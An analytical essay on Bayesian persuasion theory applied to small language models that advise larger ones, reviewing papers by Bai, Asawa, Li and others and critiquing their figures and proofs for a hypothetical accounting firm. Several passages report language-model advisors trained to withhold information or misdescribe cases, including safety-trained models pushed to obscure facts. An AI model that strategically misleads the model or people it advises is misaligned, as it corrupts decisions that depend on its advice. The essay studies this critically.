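Crawford and Sobel prove, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better in the most informative equilibrium as the two sides' preferences become more similar. Less informative equilibria always exist too, including one in which the receiver ignores every message, so similar preferences make good communication possible but don't guarantee it.

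Here, an advisor that could commit to a strategy would reveal the state exactly, however large its bias, and the receiver's error would be zero. The advisor's loss from its bias is the same whatever it reveals, so it can reduce only the loss from the receiver's uncertainty. In the courtroom example, commitment did not help the judge. The value of commitment to a receiver therefore depends on the advisor's objective, and Kamenica reports cases where a receiver gains when the advisor becomes less credible.

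Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is a reasonable assumption, including drug trials registered in advance and organisations with fixed review procedures. The firm's advisor, a small model with frozen weights and a fixed prompt, resembles these because it applies one rule to every return and cannot reconsider after seeing the case. But the receiver also has to know the rule. Nobody can work it out by inspecting 7 billion weights, and the firm may replace the advisor with a new version next month. The receiver therefore has to learn the rule from a description it trusts or from a record of past cases.

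### Learning the strategy from past cases

*Designing Inferable Signaling Schemes for Bayesian Persuasion* (Probine, Karabag and Topcu, October 2025) studies a receiver that starts without knowing the advisor's strategy. After each round, the receiver sees the true state and adds the case to its counts. If 12 of 20 past "guilty" reports concerned guilty people, it treats the next such report as 60% reliable. The advisor still commits to one strategy throughout.

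Such a receiver loses the no-harm guarantee at first. Suppose the report is pure noise and the judge has seen one earlier case. In Probine and colleagues' model, she bases her estimate entirely on that case, so there is a 30% chance that she convicts everyone and a 70% chance that she acquits everyone. She is right 58% of the time on average, compared with 70% if she had ignored the report.

Learning also costs the advisor something. Probine and colleagues bound its loss after *k* rounds, relative to a receiver that knows the strategy, by

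Σ √(*p(s)*/*k*) · ν(*s*)/*d(s)*,

where the sum runs over messages. Here *p(s)* is how often the advisor sends message *s*, ν(*s*) measures how uncertain the state remains after it, and *d(s)* is the distance from the posterior to the nearest point at which the receiver would change its action. The prosecutor's best report leaves the judge exactly at such a point, so *d* is zero and the bound gives him no protection. Small errors in her estimate would lead her to acquit in many of the cases that he was counting on.

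The prosecutor can protect himself by making the report more honest. If it labels only 2/7 of innocent defendants "guilty", a defendant with that label is guilty with probability 0.6. A judge who knows the strategy then convicts 50% of defendants, and 80% of her verdicts are right. Once a learning judge has seen 4,800 cases, the bound guarantees that her conviction rate is no more than five percentage points below that of a judge who knows the strategy, though far fewer cases may be enough in practice. Probine and colleagues found the same tendency in an example about public safety alerts, where strategies optimised for learners used fewer messages and made the receiver's best actions more distinct. An advisor whose receiver must learn from experience therefore has a reason to be clearer than one whose receiver already knows its strategy.

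The firm's receiver doesn't learn between calls, because its weights are fixed. To play this part, it would need a record of past notes and outcomes in its prompt, and somebody would have to establish the correct treatment of each past return. Free-text notes are also hard to count, since few repeat word for word. The firm could ask for a standard verdict and confidence level at the end of each note, and keep counts for those.

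### Wrong priors and framing

The courtroom calculation assumes that the judge's prior is right. Suppose she believes that 30% of defendants are guilty when the true figure is 10%. She uses Bayes' rule correctly and knows the investigation's error rates, so she still convicts whenever the report reads "guilty". The report lowers her share of correct verdicts from 90% to 61%, because it names 39 innocent people for every 10 guilty ones. A frontier model whose idea of a typical return comes from the public internet could make the same mistake about an unusual set of clients.

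*Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors* (Alonso and Câmara, 2016) studies advisors and receivers who start from different beliefs. As Kamenica summarises the result, if the receiver's action depends only on the average state it expects, the advisor almost always gains from some strategy. This holds even if the receiver already errs in the advisor's favour, when one might expect the advisor to keep quiet.

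An advisor may also be able to change the receiver's prior. In *Bayesian Persuasion*, a message has an effect only through its correlation with the state, so its wording is irrelevant. *Information Design with Large Language Models* (Dütting, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) adds a framing, which is text the advisor chooses before it learns the state. In the paper's example, the framing is a clothing brand's slogan, which is the same for every product. The signal is the brand's discounts, which carry information because they vary with quality. The framing sets the receiver's prior in a way that need not follow Bayes' rule. The receiver then uses Bayes' rule to update that prior on the signal.

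If a framing raises the judge's starting belief from 0.3 to 0.4 while the true rate stays at 30%, the prosecutor can name two thirds of the innocent as guilty. The judge then convicts 77% of defendants and judges 53% of all defendants correctly. At a starting belief of 0.5, the judge would convict everyone without any evidence. Raising the belief from 0.3 to 0.5 takes a log-odds shift of only 0.85, well below the average shift that an opinion attributed to a dog produced in the small models Guo and colleagues tested.

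A framing can also hurt the advisor. If the prosecutor keeps the report designed for a belief of 0.30 and his framing leaves the judge's belief at 0.29, her posterior after "guilty" is 0.488, and convictions fall from 60% to zero. Dütting and colleagues prove that such jumps are typical when the signalling strategy is fixed, and that finding even a nearly optimal framing is then computationally intractable in general. With only two states, as in the courtroom, a simple search would be enough. If the advisor adjusts its strategy along with the framing, the jumps disappear. At a belief of 0.29, a redesigned report still gets 59% convicted. An advisor whose training changes its wording and its choice of content together is in this easier position.

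Dütting and colleagues also used language models to predict how readers would respond to slogans and to search for better ones. They call their tests of those predictions preliminary. The theory does not specify how much a given phrase will influence a given receiver.

### A receiver with knowledge of its own

The judge so far knows nothing about a defendant beyond the prosecutor's report, but a frontier model already knows a great deal that it can apply to a tax return. That knowledge seems to restore the promise of useful advice. The prosecutor's report leaves the judge balanced between two verdicts, so even a little extra information helps her, as Kamenica and Gentzkow observe.

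Suppose the judge has a private test that is right 80% of the time for both guilty and innocent defendants. Without a report, she follows the test and is right 80% of the time. If the prosecutor doesn't know about the test and sends his old report, she clears 40 of every 100 defendants with certainty and uses the test on the other 60, which makes 88% of her verdicts right. She then convicts 30% of defendants, fewer than the 38% she would have convicted without the report.

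A prosecutor who knows about the test can design his report so that the judge gains nothing from it. His best report leads her to put the probability of guilt at 0.2 for five defendants in six and at 0.8 for the sixth. A positive test is then just enough to make her convict at 0.2, and a negative test is just too weak to make her acquit at 0.8. She convicts 43% of defendants, and 80% of her verdicts are right, the same as with the test alone. A receiver's own knowledge raises the minimum it can expect to achieve on average with advice, but an advisor that has adapted to that knowledge can still leave it no better off than it would be without the advice.

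An advisor can adapt to a receiver without seeing what the receiver knows. *Learning to Persuade Privately Informed Receivers* (Vurankaya and Topcu, 2026) considers an advisor that observes only the true state and the receiver's choice between two actions. The advisor tries different messages, notes where the receiver's choices change, and infers what information the receiver must be getting from its private source. Its total shortfall against a fully informed advisor grows roughly as *T*^(3/4) over *T* rounds, so the shortfall per round shrinks slowly. By that bound, cutting it to a tenth takes 10,000 times as many rounds. The method is far from practical, because the advisor must know the receiver's utilities and computing its final strategy takes exponential time. Still, reward training gives an advisor the same kind of data, since the advisor sends notes and observes the answers that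 follow.

### Persuasion in ordinary language

The courtroom example needs only two messages, but a language model can write an enormous number of different notes. *Verbalized Bayesian Persuasion* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2025) has language models play both sides of the classic games in text. The prosecutor's model gets a description of a case instead of a binary state, and writes a statement for the judge's model. To keep the game manageable, the prosecutor selects from existing evidence rather than designing an investigation.

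The weights stay fixed, and each side's strategy is a prompt, such as an instruction about tone or level of detail. The procedure starts with a small pool of prompts for each side and estimates the payoffs of every pairing by running the models. It then finds a balanced mix of prompts for each side and asks a language model to propose a better reply to the opponent's current mix. That reply joins the pool, and the process repeats. For commitment, Li and colleagues copied into the judge's prompt the parts of the prosecutor's prompt that shape its messages. For obedience, they reduced the prosecutor's reward when a sampled alternative action would have suited the judge better.

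When another model reduced each statement to one of two extremes, such as "guilty" or "innocent", play moved towards the classic solution. The amount the two sides could still gain by changing strategy fell to about 0.1 after ten iterations. Results with free text were only slightly worse. As the theory predicts, the prosecutor's model learned to describe the guilty accurately while misdescribing some of the innocent. Safety-trained models tended not to hide information at first, so Li and colleagues added a step to encourage them to obscure it, but this made little difference in a later test.

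The tests that removed one component at a time are more informative about the theory's assumptions. Removing the obedience penalty substantially changed the rate of lying, while removing the description of the prosecutor's strategy from the judge's prompt had little effect. Li and colleagues suggest that reputation substituted for commitment over repeated play, but each game in this test lasted one round, so a reputation could form only across iterations of the search. Alternatively, the judge's model may have made little use of the description. It is easy to tell a receiver how its advisor chooses messages, but the experiment gives little evidence that doing so changes what the receiver does.

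In games of several rounds with the same judge, the prosecutor's model ended up lying less and being more honest than in the single-round game. Its lying rose and fell during the search, and when it lied too much, the judge's model disregarded its messages, which hurt both sides. Li and colleagues compare this to bargaining, because a strategy works only if the receiver accepts it. A receiver can threaten to disregard messages in this way only if it remembers earlier rounds, and the firm's receiver would not remember them unless the firm supplied the history.

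These receivers had prompts tuned to the game and numerical rewards for the right verdict. A frontier model that reads a note about a tax return has neither, and its possible states are harder to list than "guilty" and "innocent". In a LessWrong discussion titled *Bayesian persuasion*, one participant expects that defining the world states will be practically impossible in most cases. Kamenica and Gentzkow partly address this by defining the state as whatever the most informative available investigation would reveal. For the firm, that could be the verdict its best reviewer would reach with the complete file, and a narrow question with a few possible answers would then fit the theory fairly well. Bai and colleagues apply the classic theory to such questions, with a small advisor and a larger receiver.

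## A small model that selects information for a larger one

In May 2024, Bai and colleagues turned the theory of persuasion into a training method, and they seem to have been the first to do so for a small model that advises a larger one. Their advisor picks one of several ready-made notes for the receiver to read, rather than writing its own. The accounting firm could copy this by preparing seven notes about each tax return and training its small model to choose the most useful one.

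They trained two advisors, GPT-2 with 124 million parameters and Phi-2 with 2.7 billion. The receivers were open models from 2023 and 2024, such as Llama 2, Llama 3, Mistral and Vicuna, and had 2.7 to 34 billion parameters. None was a closed commercial model, although the paper presents the method as a way to align black-box models.

### Seven notes on a ground-beef problem

One example in the paper comes from GSM8K, a set of primary-school word problems. A market sells 210 kg of ground beef on Thursday, twice as much on Friday, 130 kg on Saturday and half of Saturday's amount on Sunday. It had planned to sell 500 kg in all. How much more did it sell than planned? The four days add up to 825 kg, so the answer is 325 kg.

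Before the advisor does anything, another model, Llama3-8B-Instruct, writes an item of information on each of seven aspects of the problem.

| Item | What it tells the receiver |
|---|---|
| Known data | The daily figures, with Friday as 2 × 210 and Sunday as 0.5 × 130 |
| Objective | Find how much the market sold beyond its plan |
| Methodology | Work out the total, then the excess |
| Procedure summary | Add 210 + 420 + 130 + 65, then subtract the plan |
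| Solution verification | Check the total against the days, and check that the answer makes sense |
| Assumptions | The data and the calculations are correct |
| Error analysis | Mistakes are possible, so double-check |

These items stand in for the possible states of the world. An item's prior is the probability that a language model would write it for this problem, rescaled so the seven priors sum to one. The advisor writes a message, which the printed training code limits to 50 tokens. A program then uses Bayes' rule to compute each item's posterior probability given the message, draws one item from that posterior, and puts it into the receiver's prompt after the question. The printed prompt contains an instruction to integrate the extra context and think step by step, but it does not include the advisor's message.

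Suppose each of the seven items starts with a probability of 1/7, and the advisor writes "add the four days, then subtract the plan". If that message is 12 times as likely under the procedure summary as under each other item, the posterior probability of the procedure summary is 12/18, or two thirds. The receiver will then probably get the procedure summary, which leaves it only the arithmetic to do. Without the message, the receiver would be as likely to get the item stating that the data are correct as to get the procedure summary.

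Training adjusts the advisor so that helpful items get more of the posterior. The loss is the average, over items *c*, of

μ(*c*|*s*) · *v(x, c)*,

where μ(*c*|*s*) is the posterior after message *s*, and *v(x, c)* is the logarithm of the probability that a receiver gives the correct answer to problem *x* after reading item *c*. As printed, the formula lacks a minus sign, and minimising it would favour the least helpful items. The working code presumably used −*v*.

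### How much of the gain belongs to the advisor

Bai and colleagues tested eleven receivers on GSM8K, on MATH (a set of competition problems) and on HumanEval (164 short programming tasks). Each receiver answered with no items, with all seven, with one item from the prior, and with one from the advisor's posterior. The figures are average percentages of correct answers. The paper doesn't give a HumanEval average for receivers with all seven items, so 29.2 is the average of their eleven separate scores.

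| What the receiver read | GSM8K | MATH | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No item | 35.3 | 7.1 | 30.6 |
| All items | 40.8 | 11.6 | 29.2 |
| One random item (from the prior) | 43.5 | 9.1 | 28.6 |
| GPT-2's choice | 47.6 | 11.2 | 32.5 |
| Phi-2's choice | 53.2 | 12.7 | 35.6 |

According to the abstract, GPT-2 improves mathematics performance by an average of 16.1%. This is the mean of two relative gains over using a random item, 9.5% on GSM8K (4.1 percentage points) and 22.6% on MATH (2.1 percentage points).

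On GSM8K, adding an item chosen by GPT-2 raises scores by 12.3 points, while adding a random item raises them by 8.2. Two thirds of the improvement therefore comes from the items themselves, which Llama3-8B-Instruct wrote, and one third from GPT-2's selection. When Phi-2 chooses the item, selection accounts for more of the improvement, 9.7 of 17.9 points.

Even these shares may overstate the advisor's skill, because the "random" baseline did not give every item an equal chance. A text's probability falls with each token it contains. If Bai and colleagues used the probability of the whole item without correcting for length (they don't say), the prior would be heavily biased towards the shortest item. In the ground-beef problem, the shortest item is the objective, which only restates the question. An advisor could then beat the baseline by choosing any longer item.

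Llama3-8B-Instruct, which wrote the hints, was also one of the eleven receivers, and it had the highest unaided score on all three tests. It also scored higher alone than any of the other ten did with Phi-2 choosing their items: 73.5 against at most 62.6 on GSM8K, 18.1 against 16.0 on MATH, and 56.7 against 53.2 on HumanEval. On these tests, anyone able to run Llama3-8B-Instruct would have got better results by using it to answer the questions directly than by giving its hints to one of the other receivers.

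When Llama3-8B-Instruct read its own items, the choice of item added little. Its GSM8K score rose from 73.5 to 74.5 with GPT-2 as advisor and to 75.4 with Phi-2. The test set has about 1,000 problems, so each score has a standard error of roughly 1.4 points, and neither gain is clearly distinguishable from chance. Weaker receivers gained far more. With GPT-2 as advisor, Vicuna-7B rose from 14.9 to 35.1. A frontier receiver would be even stronger than Llama3-8B-Instruct, so the large average gains are a poor forecast for the firm.

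On MATH, giving the receiver all seven items worked slightly better than letting GPT-2 choose among them, and it needs no training. GPT-2's choice beat the full set for only three of the eleven receivers, whereas Phi-2's did so for nine. Bai and colleagues defend selection partly because it adds less to the prompt. On GSM8K, the full set lengthened the prompt by 26% and Phi-2's choice lengthened it by 6.9%, for a reported improvement of 22.5%. However, the 6.9% is relative to a prompt with no item, while the 22.5% is relative to a random item. The comparison also doesn't count the work of writing seven items for every question and running the advisor.

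Too much information hurt some receivers. One receiver, Phi-2, scored 56.0 on GSM8K with no items and 41.0 with all seven. This is a reason to select items, provided that sending none is also an option, but the method always sends an item.

On HumanEval, adding a random item lowered the receivers' average score from 30.6 to 28.6, so about half of GPT-2's reported 13.7% gain over a random item only offsets that drop. Compared with giving the receivers no item, GPT-2's choices raised the average by 1.9 points, or about three of the 164 tasks. Two of the eleven receivers did worse with GPT-2's choices than with no item, though only Llama2-13B-Chat did worse by more than one task. Phi-2's choices improved all eleven, by five points on average.

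Phi-2 has few parameters, but on its own it scored higher on GSM8K than every other receiver except Llama3-8B-Instruct. GPT-2 is therefore the fairer test of whether a weak model can steer a stronger one, and it produced smaller gains.

### Harder problems and other subjects

Bai and colleagues also trained advisors only on the easier MATH problems, levels 1 to 3, and tested them on levels 4 and 5. On the harder problems, the advisors' choices still beat no item and a random item, and for most receivers they also beat the full set. The advisor only had to recognise which kind of hint helps, without solving the problem, and the kind that helps may change little with difficulty.

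Advisors trained on one of the two mathematics sets also kept most of their effect when tested on the other. For each test set, the columns compare an advisor trained on that set with one trained on the other.

| Advisor and test | Trained on the same set | Trained on the other set |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 on GSM8K | 47.6 | 46.2 |
| Phi-2 on GSM8K | 53.2 | 50.3 |
| GPT-2 on MATH | 11.2 | 10.9 |
| Phi-2 on MATH | 12.7 | 12.5 |

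In the GSM8K results for transferred advisors, the Phi-2 and GPT-2 scores differ by a whole number of percentage points for all eleven receivers, even though the scores are given to one decimal place. By chance, only about one gap in ten would be a whole number. Bai and colleagues do not explain the pattern, and until someone does, the Phi-2 and GPT-2 averages deserve less weight than the rest.

Good transfer could mean that the advisor learned something general about hints, or that it learned a fixed rule, such as "prefer the procedure summary", which would transfer just as well and would not require reading the problem. The paper's four conditions do not include always giving the same kind of item, though that comparison would have been easy to run. If a fixed rule explains the gain, the firm could write the rule into its prompt and do without an advisor.

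### A belief update that the receiver never makes

Unlike the judge, the receiver is not given the signalling strategy. Its prompt contains only a question and a hint, and a function in the training code computes the revised belief. The theorem that advice cannot make a rational receiver worse off on average therefore does not apply, and the receiver has no information about the advisor that would help it discount a misleading item. The practical claim that selection raises scores is unaffected, since it never depended on the receiver being rational.

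The items also reveal no hidden facts. All the numbers in the ground-beef problem are in the question, so a judge with unlimited reasoning ability would learn nothing from the procedure summary. The summary helps a language model because it does part of the reasoning. In Dütting and colleagues' terms, the items are closer to framing than to signals.

The results are hard to reconcile with Bayes' rule. As in the courtroom, posteriors must average to the prior. If the procedure summary starts with a probability of 1/7, every message that raises it to two thirds must be balanced by others that lower it, and over many rounds the receiver would still get the procedure summary one time in seven. It would see the same mix of items as without an advisor, and since the printed prompt shows it nothing else from the advisor, its average score could not change.

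So GPT-2's 4.1 points on GSM8K must come from some departure from the theory, and the appendix contains a likely one. The training code first draws an item and then has the advisor write a message about it, as the theory requires. But in the printed prompt, the advisor is given all seven items and told to summarise the most important details, so its message does not depend on which item was drawn. Bayes' rule then just scores items by how well they match the advisor's summary, and a useful item can score highest every time. On this reading, Bai and colleagues built a trained selector of hints, and its success is not evidence that Bayesian persuasion works on language models.

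Training also needs more than black-box access. Because *v* is the probability of the correct answer, training requires known correct answers and a receiver whose token probabilities are visible. For the firm, this would mean training the advisor with an open model, then using it with the frontier model through text alone. The tests with eleven receivers make that plausible among models of similar age and size, but they provide little evidence about whether it would work with a much stronger receiver.

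The set-up built in the premise that the advisor shares its owner's objective, because *v* rewards correct answers. No experiment gave an advisor a different objective, such as getting a deduction approved whatever the facts, or tested whether a receiver would notice. The premise about heeding good advice and rejecting bad advice was tested only by accident, when random items lowered the programming scores. Llama3-8B-Instruct's HumanEval score fell from 56.7 to 53.2 after it read a random item that it had written itself.

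### What the regret bound promises

The paper's theorem concerns an advisor that learns over *T* rounds. Its regret *R* is the total utility it would have earned from the best single signalling strategy, chosen with hindsight, minus the total it actually earned. Bai and colleagues state that some learning algorithm keeps this to

*R* = O(*m*^(3/2) √(*T* log *T*)),

where *m* is the number of responses the receiver could give. Divided by *T*, the bound shrinks towards zero as rounds accumulate, so for a fixed *m* the advisor's average result approaches that of the best fixed strategy.

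How quickly it does so depends on *m*. The proof takes its bound from *Optimal Rates and Efficient Algorithms for Online Bayesian Persuasion* (Bernasconi, Celli and colleagues, 2023), which gives the constant as 16 for utilities between 0 and 1. Regret per round cannot exceed 1 on that scale, so the bound is informative only once it falls below 1. With two possible responses, that takes about 20,000 rounds, compared with the 7,500 training problems in GSM8K. With four responses it takes about 200,000 rounds, and with a thousand, roughly 8 trillion.

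A language model has far more than a thousand possible responses. Llama 2 chooses each token from a vocabulary of 32,000, so there are about 10^450 possible answers of 100 tokens. With that many answers, the bound holds for any advisor, even one that never learns. It could be informative only if the firm reduced the receiver's answer to a choice such as "allow" or "disallow". The advisor's utility in the experiments does not fit the scale either, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit.

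Bernasconi and colleagues use *m* for the number of types a receiver can have. A sender repeatedly meets a receiver of unknown type, and each type has its own utility function. This definition would suit a model-agnostic advisor quite well, since the types could be the different large models it might face. With eleven types, the bound becomes informative after about 5 million rounds, which is still a lot but imaginable. Bai and colleagues replace the types in the original proof with responses. They don't justify this substitution, which isn't obvious because an opponent picks the receiver's type, whereas the response depends on what the advisor sends.

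The original paper also shows that when the sender does not know the receiver's type, finding the best strategy is NP-hard and, under standard assumptions, no algorithm that runs in polynomial time per round can make the average regret approach zero. Bernasconi and colleagues avoid this by letting the sender offer a menu of signalling strategies, from which the receiver picks the one that suits its type. This lowers the bound on total regret to √(*mT*) for *m* types and *T* rounds, so with eleven types, 1,100 rounds would be enough to bring the bound down to 0.1 per round. The firm knows which model it is calling, so it may not need the menu, but it would need each model's utility function, which no vendor publishes.

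Bai and colleagues trained GPT-2 and Phi-2 with AdamW, a standard method for adjusting a network's weights. AdamW is not one of these algorithms, so the theorem does not cover the advisors in their tables.

The proof also appears to contain a slip in the obedience constraint. Bernasconi and colleagues correctly write it with the receiver's utility *u*, but Bai and colleagues use the advisor's utility *v*. In the courtroom example, their version would rule out any recommendation to acquit, because the prosecutor always prefers a conviction. The prosecutor could only recommend convicting all 100 defendants, and the judge would ignore that advice. Replacing *v* with *u* fixes this step and leaves the rest of the argument intact, since the constraint stays linear. The slip makes no difference when the advisor and receiver rank the answers in the same way, but when their aims conflict, the printed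 theorem describes advice that the receiver has no reason to follow.

The correction helps less than it might because Bai and colleagues define *u* as the probability that the receiver gives to a response. The receiver's most likely response then counts as its best choice, even if it is wrong. A receiver can therefore satisfy this version of obedience perfectly even when a bad hint leads it to a false answer.

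Even if the bound were sound and tight, it would measure success only by the advisor's utility. For example, a prosecutor with low regret obtains nearly as many convictions as the best strategy allows. Convergence therefore benefits the firm only if the advisor's reward is the right one.

### A revised version and later work

Bai and colleagues later revised the paper. An undated project page, *llm persuader*, describes the same framework with 13 receivers and presents it as usable with models behind an API. It reports that Phi-2 improved mathematical reasoning by 50.8% and code generation by 15.4%, but does not give the baseline. In the 2024 results, the gains from Phi-2's choice over using no item were 50.7% on GSM8K and 16.3% on HumanEval, so the new mathematics figure may use that easier baseline. If so, the improvement attributed to the advisor again includes help that came from the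 items themselves. The page mentions no test with a misaligned advisor.

The paper may not have passed peer review. A bibliography of the first author's work up to October 2025 (*Fengshuo Bai*) lists it only as a 2024 preprint. The news on Bai's own page up to January 2026 (*Fengshuo Bai*) does not name it among accepted papers, although it mentions some acceptances without titles. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

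Later research has used the theory more than the method. In *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models*, Cheng and You (2025) use Bayesian persuasion to build environments from existing data on people persuading each other, where they evaluate and train language models as persuaders. They study how well a model persuades, whereas Bai and colleagues wanted to improve the receiver's answers.

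*Make an Offer They Can't Refuse* supplies the step missing from the receiver's prompt. Its persuader explains in the conversation what types of persuader it might be and what each would say, so that the other party can use what it says to update its beliefs. A salesperson might say that dealers with sound cars offer an inspection and dealers with bad ones do not, and then offer one. This is weaker than the prosecutor's commitment because the receiver has only the persuader's word for the description. The firm could avoid this weakness by putting a record of past notes and outcomes into the prompt itself.

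An advisor that can only choose from seven prepared items can be no more useful than the best of them, and in these experiments a stronger model had to write the items. Asawa and colleagues remove that limit by training the small model to write its own advice.

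## Advisors trained on the reward of the larger model's answers

In one experiment by Asawa and colleagues, a small model advised a larger one on writing reviews for named readers. A reader called Matei wanted reviews of ten words, but neither model was told this. Before training, the advisor assumed he liked detailed analysis and recommended 500 to 600 words on *Frankenstein*. After training only on scores for the reviews that the larger model wrote with its advice, it recommended 8 to 10 words.

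A stronger model wrote the hints in Bai and colleagues' experiments, so the results did not show whether a small model can contribute anything of its own. Asawa and colleagues' advisors have no expert examples to copy, so anything useful in their advice must come from the small model's earlier training or from the scores it received while being trained as an advisor.

### From a score to better advice

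For the accounting firm, one round of training would go like this.

1. The advisor reads a past return whose correct treatment the firm knows, and writes eight different notes about it.
2. The receiver answers the return eight times, each time with one of the notes in its prompt.
3. A program scores each answer 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and credits the score to the note.
4. The training software adjusts the advisor's weights so that notes like the successful ones become more likely.

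The last step uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which grades each note against the others in its group. If note *i* earns reward *r(i)*, its advantage is

*A(i)* = (*r(i)* − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Suppose three of the eight notes lead to right answers. The mean is 0.375 and the standard deviation 0.48, so each successful note has an advantage of +1.29 and each failed one −0.77. GRPO raises the probability of the tokens in the successful notes and lowers the probability of those in the failed ones. *Prompt-R1* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of GRPO that keeps these changes small in two ways. Once a token's probability has moved by more than a set fraction in one update, moving it further adds nothing to the training objective. A penalty also grows as the model moves away from its starting point.

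If all eight notes succeed or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the advisor learns nothing from that return. The firm most wants help with returns that the receiver always gets wrong, but the advisor can't learn from those until some note happens to work. In a coding experiment, Asawa and colleagues dropped the training problems that the receiver never solved in five unaided attempts, which left 56 of 100.

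The scores are also noisy because a receiver can get a return right despite a bad note. Suppose a receiver succeeds 70% of the time with one note and 50% with another. If it answers once with each, the better note scores higher in 35% of cases, the worse note scores higher in 15%, and they tie in the remaining 50%. Averaging several answers per note would reduce the noise, but Asawa and colleagues found this too expensive.

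Training needs only the receiver's text, whereas Bai and colleagues' method needed its token probabilities. But with 200 examples, 20 passes through them and 8 notes per example in each pass, the receiver has to answer 200 × 20 × 8 = 32,000 times. Asawa and colleagues estimate that this would cost thousands of dollars with a frontier model, so they trained the advisors with cheaper receivers, such as GPT-4o mini, and then attached them to frontier models. None of the advisors in their frontier results had been trained with the model they were advising. They expect training directly with a frontier receiver to work better, but they did not test this.

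### Before, after or during the work

In the simplest design, the advisor writes a note, and the receiver reads it and answers. In a three-step design, the receiver first drafts an answer, the advisor comments on the draft, and the receiver revises it. This makes the advisor's job easier because it can look for mistakes instead of anticipating them. The three-step design worked better on tax questions, but the receiver has to answer twice. During training, the firm could collect the first drafts once and reuse them.

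For longer jobs, such as repairing software, Asawa and colleagues used a multi-turn design. The advisor writes a note at the start, the receiver takes five actions, and the advisor reads what happened and writes another note. Longer gaps between notes save money but give the advisor less influence.

The receiver could also decide when to ask for advice, which should have saved notes for when it was stuck, but frontier models rarely asked. Without access to their weights, the firm can't train them to ask more often, so it would have to put the notes into the prompt itself.

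### Results on four kinds of task

In the tax test, RuleArena, a model is given one person's tax details and the complete filing instructions, and must calculate the amount due or refunded. Asawa and colleagues used its easiest level, with 75 examples for training and 25 for testing. In a second test, the model had to translate sentences into English from Kalamang, a language with very little written text. This test had 200 training and 50 test sentences. Translations were scored from 0 to 100 using chrF, which measures how many short runs of characters a translation shares with a reference translation. A human expert scores 51.6.

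In the coding test, the receiver fixed bugs in Tenacity, a Python library, and the advisor tried to make the receiver finish in fewer steps. An unfixed bug scored 0, and a fixed one scored between 0.5 and 1, with higher scores for fewer steps. For example, a fix in 10 steps scored 0.875 and one in 30 steps scored 0.625. The review test scored each review on how close it came to its reader's preferred length, with 1 for an exact match and 0.5 for a review twice that length.

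| Test and number of test cases | Receiver | Alone | With trained advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax returns, % right (25) | GPT-4.1 mini | 64.8 | 76.8 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 67.2 | 85.6 |
| Kalamang, chrF (50) | GPT-4o mini | 33.1 | 45.8 |
| | Claude 4.5 Haiku | 40.2 | 45.1 |
| | GPT-5 | 46.2 | 47.8 |
| Coding, average steps (49) | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| | Gemini 3 Pro | 31.7 | 26.3 |
| | GPT-5 | 8.1 | 7.1 |
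| Review length, 5 readers (50) | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 0.43 | 0.84 |
| Review length, 100 readers (500) | GPT-4o mini | 0.62 | 0.85 |

The tax result is closest to the firm's case but is based on the fewest examples. All the tax scores are multiples of 0.8%, which would fit five runs on each of 25 returns. If so, GPT-5.2's gain of 18.4 points means it got between four and five more returns right on an average run. Repeating the same returns reduces the noise in the receiver's answers but provides little evidence of how the advisor would do on other returns. GPT-5.2 could also have got some returns right alone and wrong with advice, which the average would not show.

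The headline figures for this work need care. In the final abstract, Asawa and colleagues report a 27.4% improvement on taxes for GPT-5.2, which is the relative gain from 67.2 to 85.6. In an earlier abstract on the conference website, they reported 71% for GPT-5. They also say in the final abstract that the advisor cut Gemini 3 Pro's coding steps by 24.6%, but the fall from 31.7 to 26.3 is only 17%. The 24.6% figure matches the result for Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cheaper model used in training.

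Gemini 2.5 Flash took fewer steps with the trained advisor and still resolved 61.2% of the faults, the same share as without it. Simply telling the model to be efficient had no measurable effect. The trained advisor also gave more modest advice than the untrained one. For one fault, the untrained advisor wrote a plan for the whole repair, with a guess at the cause and sample code, while the trained one gave a single search command to find the relevant lines.

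The largest gains were on personal preferences, which no receiver could know in advance. With five readers, GPT-4o mini scored 0.94 on review length after the advisor was trained, and it matched the reader's preferred reading level 99.6% of the time. Putting every reader's true preferences into one prompt worked less well, and with 100 readers such a list hardly helped (0.63, against 0.62 without it). A tougher comparison would be a program that looks up one reader's preferred length and puts only that into the prompt. The advisor had to discover the preferences from scores. A lookup program can't do this, but it could use the preferences once the advisor has found them.

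Discovery was also easier because the advisor's instructions told it to think about length. After five passes through the training data, the advisor scored 0.94 with that clue and 0.75 without it. Without the clue, it needed 20 passes to catch up.

### What a weaker model can know

A weaker model could help a stronger one by reasoning better about the question or by knowing something relevant. The results favour the second explanation. On Kalamang, one advisor trained with GPT-4o mini brought three models with very different starting scores to almost the same level, between 45.1 and 47.8. The gain shrank from 12.7 points for GPT-4o mini to 1.6 for GPT-5, as would happen if the advice contained a fixed stock of knowledge about Kalamang, most of which GPT-5 already had. GPT-5 alone scored slightly higher than GPT-4o mini with its advisor, so a customer could have got the same improvement by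 switching models.

Asawa and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter advisor for GPT-4o mini on MATH-500, a set of competition problems where the advisor had nothing to learn, and found no significant gain. If reward training made a small model reason better than the model it advises, the effect should have appeared in mathematics.

On the tax task, the newer receiver, GPT-5.2, was barely better alone than GPT-4.1 mini, so it had about as much room to improve. Its larger gain from the advisor is therefore less of an exception than it looks. Both models had the complete filing instructions, so the advisor can't have helped by supplying missing rules. More likely, 40 passes through 75 returns taught the advisor which rules receivers tend to misapply, and GPT-5.2 made some of the same mistakes as the model the advisor had trained with.

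More direct evidence suggests that a model can give useful advice on a task it can't do well itself. In *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs*, Sayana, Todi and Jash (2026) trained Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write prompts for the stronger Gemini 2.5 Flash. One task was to find the first mistake in a worked solution to a bracket-matching problem. Flash-Lite succeeded only 42.5% of the time, and Flash 63%. After training, Flash-Lite wrote a prompt that raised Flash to about 91%. Given such a prompt itself, Flash-Lite reached only 47.5%.

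In the successful prompt, Flash-Lite told the receiver to distrust the solution it was checking, work through the brackets itself and compare the two. Flash-Lite was too weak to carry out this procedure itself. To help it find better prompts during training, another model wrote critiques of the receiver's failures, and Flash-Lite read a selection of past prompts with their scores and critiques before writing the next one. These critiques roughly halved the number of training steps but added less than three points to the final score.

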